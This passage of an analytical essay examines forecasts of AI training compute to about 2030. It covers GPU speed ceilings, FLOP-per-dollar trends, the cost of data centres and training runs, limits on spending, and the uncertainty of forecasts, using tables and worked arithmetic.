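Chips released since then do not show whether the predicted ceiling is right. The speed of the fastest GPUs in the data had doubled every 2.7 years. At that rate, NVIDIA would have gone from the H100's 67 trillion FLOP/s to about 145 trillion in 2025, but its B300 generation reached only about 80 trillion. It fell short because NVIDIA used the additional silicon for tensor cores, which the forecast leaves out, and built both generations on versions of the same 4-nanometre process, not because of a physical limit. AMD had already entered the predicted range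 in 2023 with the MI300X, whose datasheet lists 163 trillion FLOP/s.

*Predicting GPU Performance* overstates how much computing a dollar would buy. It estimates that GPUs at the ceiling would provide 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP per dollar over three years if prices stayed constant, but 10^22 FLOP is about what a whole GPU running at 10^14 FLOP/s would perform in that time. At $30,000 per GPU, a dollar would buy about 3 × 10^17 to 3 × 10^18 FLOP in FP32, or 1.5 to 15 times what the H100 gives on the same assumptions. In the discussion below the paper, its authors said they had wanted to forecast speed per dollar from the start but found prices too hard to estimate.

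The model also leaves out stacked circuits, which could raise the ceiling. It does not treat heat separately, though heat could stop designers from using all the transistors that fit.

### Projections to 2030

More recent forecasts begin with what developers can build. In Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) examined four possible limits: electric power, chip manufacturing, training data and latency. They concluded that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, 400 times the compute used to train Grok 4, would probably be feasible by 2030. They estimated that latency, the limit that more money can do least about, would stop runs only at about 3 × 10^30 FLOP.

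A feasible run may still be too expensive. The table shows what such a run would cost at the start of 2030. It begins from 10^18 FLOP per dollar in mid-2025, which is roughly Grok 4's figure in 2023 dollars.

| FLOP per dollar doubles every | FLOP per dollar in early 2030 | Cost of a 2 × 10^29 run |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 years | 6.3 × 10^18 | $32 billion |
| 2.5 years | 3.5 × 10^18 | $57 billion |
| 4.4 years | 2.0 × 10^18 | $98 billion |
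| No improvement | 1.0 × 10^18 | $200 billion |

In November 2026 Epoch AI wrote that current trends appear set to continue through 2030. If compute and cost grow from Grok 4's levels at Epoch's rates, a training run at the start of 2030 would use about 7 × 10^29 FLOP and cost about $140 billion. FLOP per dollar would have to keep growing 1.43-fold a year.

Data centres now under construction suggest somewhat slower growth. The largest known one, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. Meta's Hyperion should reach 3.7 million by January 2028. At 40% utilisation, 100 days on all of Hyperion would give:

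3.7 × 10^6 × 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 0.40 × 8.64 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP

On the fivefold trend, training compute would reach 2.8 × 10^28 by then. A single site running for 100 days could not supply that much, but Meta could reach it with a run of about seven months, and other developers could link several sites or train in shorter number formats.

OpenAI's plans also suggest a mild slowdown. The company expected its data centre capacity to grow from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 to "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* (2026). If that means 12 gigawatts, capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year, compared with threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. Performance per watt in leading supercomputers has been rising about 1.34-fold a year. At that rate, OpenAI's computing power would grow about 3.4-fold a year.

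The compute forecast behind *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress, reached almost the same rate by another route. It starts with the supply of chips and has no separate assumption about price:

1.35 (performance per unit of chip area) × 1.65 (chip production) × 1.5 (one developer's share) ≈ 3.3-fold a year

The first two factors imply that the world's AI computing power grows about 2.2-fold a year. By Epoch AI's count, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The third factor cannot last, because no developer's share can exceed the whole supply.

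Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, have since moved some of their dates later. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* gives Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can do all coding work as 2029, and Lifland's as the early 2030s. If they are right, such AI would arrive at about the time when growth in compute may be slowing.

Cheaper compute also lets more developers train large models. A training run of 10^26 FLOP cost about $100 million in mid-2025 and would cost about $29 million in early 2030 if FLOP per dollar doubled every 2.5 years. Epoch AI projects that about 30 notable models will have been trained with more than 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

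### When spending stops growing

Several forecasters expect growth in training compute to slow around 2028 or 2029 because spending cannot keep growing so fast. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) forecast that the slowdown would begin in about four years.

Cotra's ceiling of 1% of American GDP suggests a slightly later date. American GDP is about $30 trillion a year, so the ceiling is about $300 billion. If the cost of a training run grew 3.5-fold a year from Grok 4's $500 million, it would reach the ceiling in late 2030.

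But this is the amortised cost, and the developer has to pay for the whole cluster first. By the earlier estimate for xAI's Colossus, a 100-day run costs about a tenth as much as the machine. If no one will pay more than $300 billion for a cluster, a 100-day run can cost at most about $30 billion. On the current trend, runs will reach that cost in late 2028. Longer runs would push the date back, since the same cluster would do more work.

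After that, training compute would grow only as fast as FLOP per dollar. A thousandfold increase takes 4.3 years at fivefold annual growth, but 19 years at the 1.43-fold annual growth in FLOP per dollar since 2020.

Spending would probably not stop growing altogether. If it grew by 10% a year with the revenue of AI companies, and FLOP per dollar grew by 40%, training compute would still grow 1.5-fold a year. Slower growth in demand might also force chip sellers to accept smaller margins. But even if they sold chips for the cost of the components, a training run would be only about a third cheaper, a one-time gain equal to about one year of normal progress in FLOP per dollar.

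Weak demand could also slow hardware progress. In her 2022 update, Cotra argued that profitable AI products would attract more investment in chip research and so speed it up. By the same reasoning, if sales of AI chips level off, so will funding to design better ones, and even 40% a year would be optimistic.

Forecasts of when training spending will reach a limit have a poor record. According to Heim, Ryan Carey estimated in 2018 that growth in training compute could last another 3.5 to 10 years before a single run cost 1% of American GDP. Eight years later, the largest runs cost less than a hundredth of that, and spending is still multiplying. The trend Carey studied, in which compute doubled every few months, slowed to a rate that developers could sustain for longer. The same could happen again, with growth slowing gradually from 2027 rather than stopping abruptly.

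### How far the assumed rate matters

Over ten years, the assumed growth rate matters more than any other hardware assumption. The table shows how much compute a fixed budget of $1 billion buys, again starting at 10^18 FLOP per dollar.

| Doubling time | Annual growth | Gain in ten years | What $1 billion then buys, FLOP | Years to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 years | 50% | 59-fold | 5.9 × 10^28 | 17 |
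| 2.5 years | 32% | 16-fold | 1.6 × 10^28 | 25 |
| 4.4 years | 17% | 4.8-fold | 4.8 × 10^27 | 44 |
| No change | 0% | none | 1.0 × 10^27 | never |

The gain in the first row would be 54-fold at Epoch AI's unrounded figure of 1.74 years. That row covers the average buyer of AI chips from 2023 to 2025 and counts each chip's performance in its shortest number formats. The second row covers whole supercomputers since 2019, and the third covers 16-bit arithmetic since tensor cores arrived.

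Spending can grow faster than compute per dollar at any of these rates. If spending grows 3.5-fold a year, it rises 150-fold in four years, more than compute per dollar rises in a decade at the fastest rate in the table. A limit on spending matters just as much. *Simplified bio-anchors for upper bounds on AI timelines* compares a future in which no training run ever costs more than $1 billion with one in which runs can cost $100 billion. At the three doubling times in the table, cheaper hardware would take 11, 17 or 29 years to make up that hundredfold difference.

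A good record in the past does not make a trend safe to extend. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond worked out how quickly such forecasts go wrong in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016). They treated the cost of a technology as a random walk with a steady drift: each year, its logarithm falls by an average amount plus a random shock. They then made forecasts from past data on 53 technologies and compared them with what had happened next. In the simplest version of their model, the typical error in the logarithm is:

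error = σ × √(τ + τ² ÷ m)

Here σ is the size of a typical yearly shock, τ is the number of years ahead being forecast, and m is the number of years of data used. The first term covers future shocks, which partly cancel. The second term covers the error in the estimated rate, which does not cancel and so dominates in the long run.

If the yearly shock is 0.2 (about 20%) and the trend comes from 15 years of data, the typical error is 23% after one year, a factor of 2.3 after ten years, and a factor of 3.9 after 20 years. A 90% interval around the 16-fold gain in the second row would run from about 4-fold to 61-fold, almost the same range as that between the table's top and third rows. Farmer and Lafond also found that good and bad years tend to come in runs, which makes real errors larger than these.

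The formula assumes that the underlying rate never changes. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* instead fits more than a century of data with a curve whose growth rate increases over time. In 2023, it projected a roughly thousandfold improvement by 2030, while an ordinary exponential gives about tenfold. Price-performance would have to grow by an average of about 170% a year to reach the thousandfold projection and 39% a year to reach the tenfold one. The rate measured since 2023 is 49% a year, much closer to the ordinary exponential.

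### Objections to extending the trend

One objection to the faster rates is that they include gains that will run out, above all those from shorter number formats. Suppose number formats can be halved only twice more, for a full fourfold gain, while everything else improves at 17% a year. A dollar would then buy 19 times as much computing after ten years, slightly more than with a steady doubling every 2.5 years. After 20 years it would buy 93 times as much, compared with 256 times under the steady doubling. The objection therefore matters little for a plan that ends in 2035, if short formats prove usable for training, but it matters a great deal for Cotra's forecasts beyond 2040.

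Speed per dollar for general-purpose processors grew only about 3% a year from 2015 to 2022. Defenders of the longer trend can reply that every past source of gains also looked like the last, and that something replaced faster clocks and then multicore chips when each ran out. But a new source has to arrive in time for the trend to continue.

Another objection is that buyers pay a market price, which can rise while the technology improves. H100 rents rose 38% between October 2025 and March 2026, which cancelled a little over a year of progress if FLOP per dollar doubles every 2.5 years. For a training run planned for 2027, the rental market therefore matters more than any long-run trend. It matters much less for a run in 2036, because even a doubling of rents would delay a given level of FLOP per dollar by only 2.5 years.

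Price may also be the wrong constraint. Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end* considers the case in which developers are short of time rather than money. They would then buy the fastest chips at almost any price, and training compute would depend on how fast those chips were and how many they could get. This case fits 2026 well, when customers booked clusters months before they opened, but it fits a company with a fixed budget poorly.

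The last objection is that better algorithms reduce the compute needed to train a model of given ability. If algorithms improve threefold a year and FLOP per dollar improves 1.32-fold, the cost of training such a model falls about fourfold a year, and algorithms account for 80% of the fall on a logarithmic scale. Changing the assumed growth rates can move a forecast by more than a decade. Tom Davidson's 2023 extension of Cotra's model gave a median date of 2043 for human-level AI, and John Crox's recalculation with Epoch AI's newer growth rates gave 2030, according to Astral Codex Ten.

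None of this makes an operation cheaper. Frontier developers have used better algorithms to train more capable models, and their compute budgets have still grown. The threefold figure is also harder to measure than a chip's speed. Cotra took her slower rate from image classifiers, which needed 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012 to match the same early model. She lowered the rate further because researchers can aim directly at a fixed test and may make less progress on general ability. Later research found the opposite problem, that progress is much slower on easy tasks, where the simple improvements are already in use, than on hard ones.

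Algorithmic progress depends partly on hardware. Developers such as OpenAI use far more compute for research than for final training runs, and some of that research compute goes to experiments that show which new methods work. If compute becomes expensive or stops growing, developers can run fewer large experiments, and algorithmic progress may slow.
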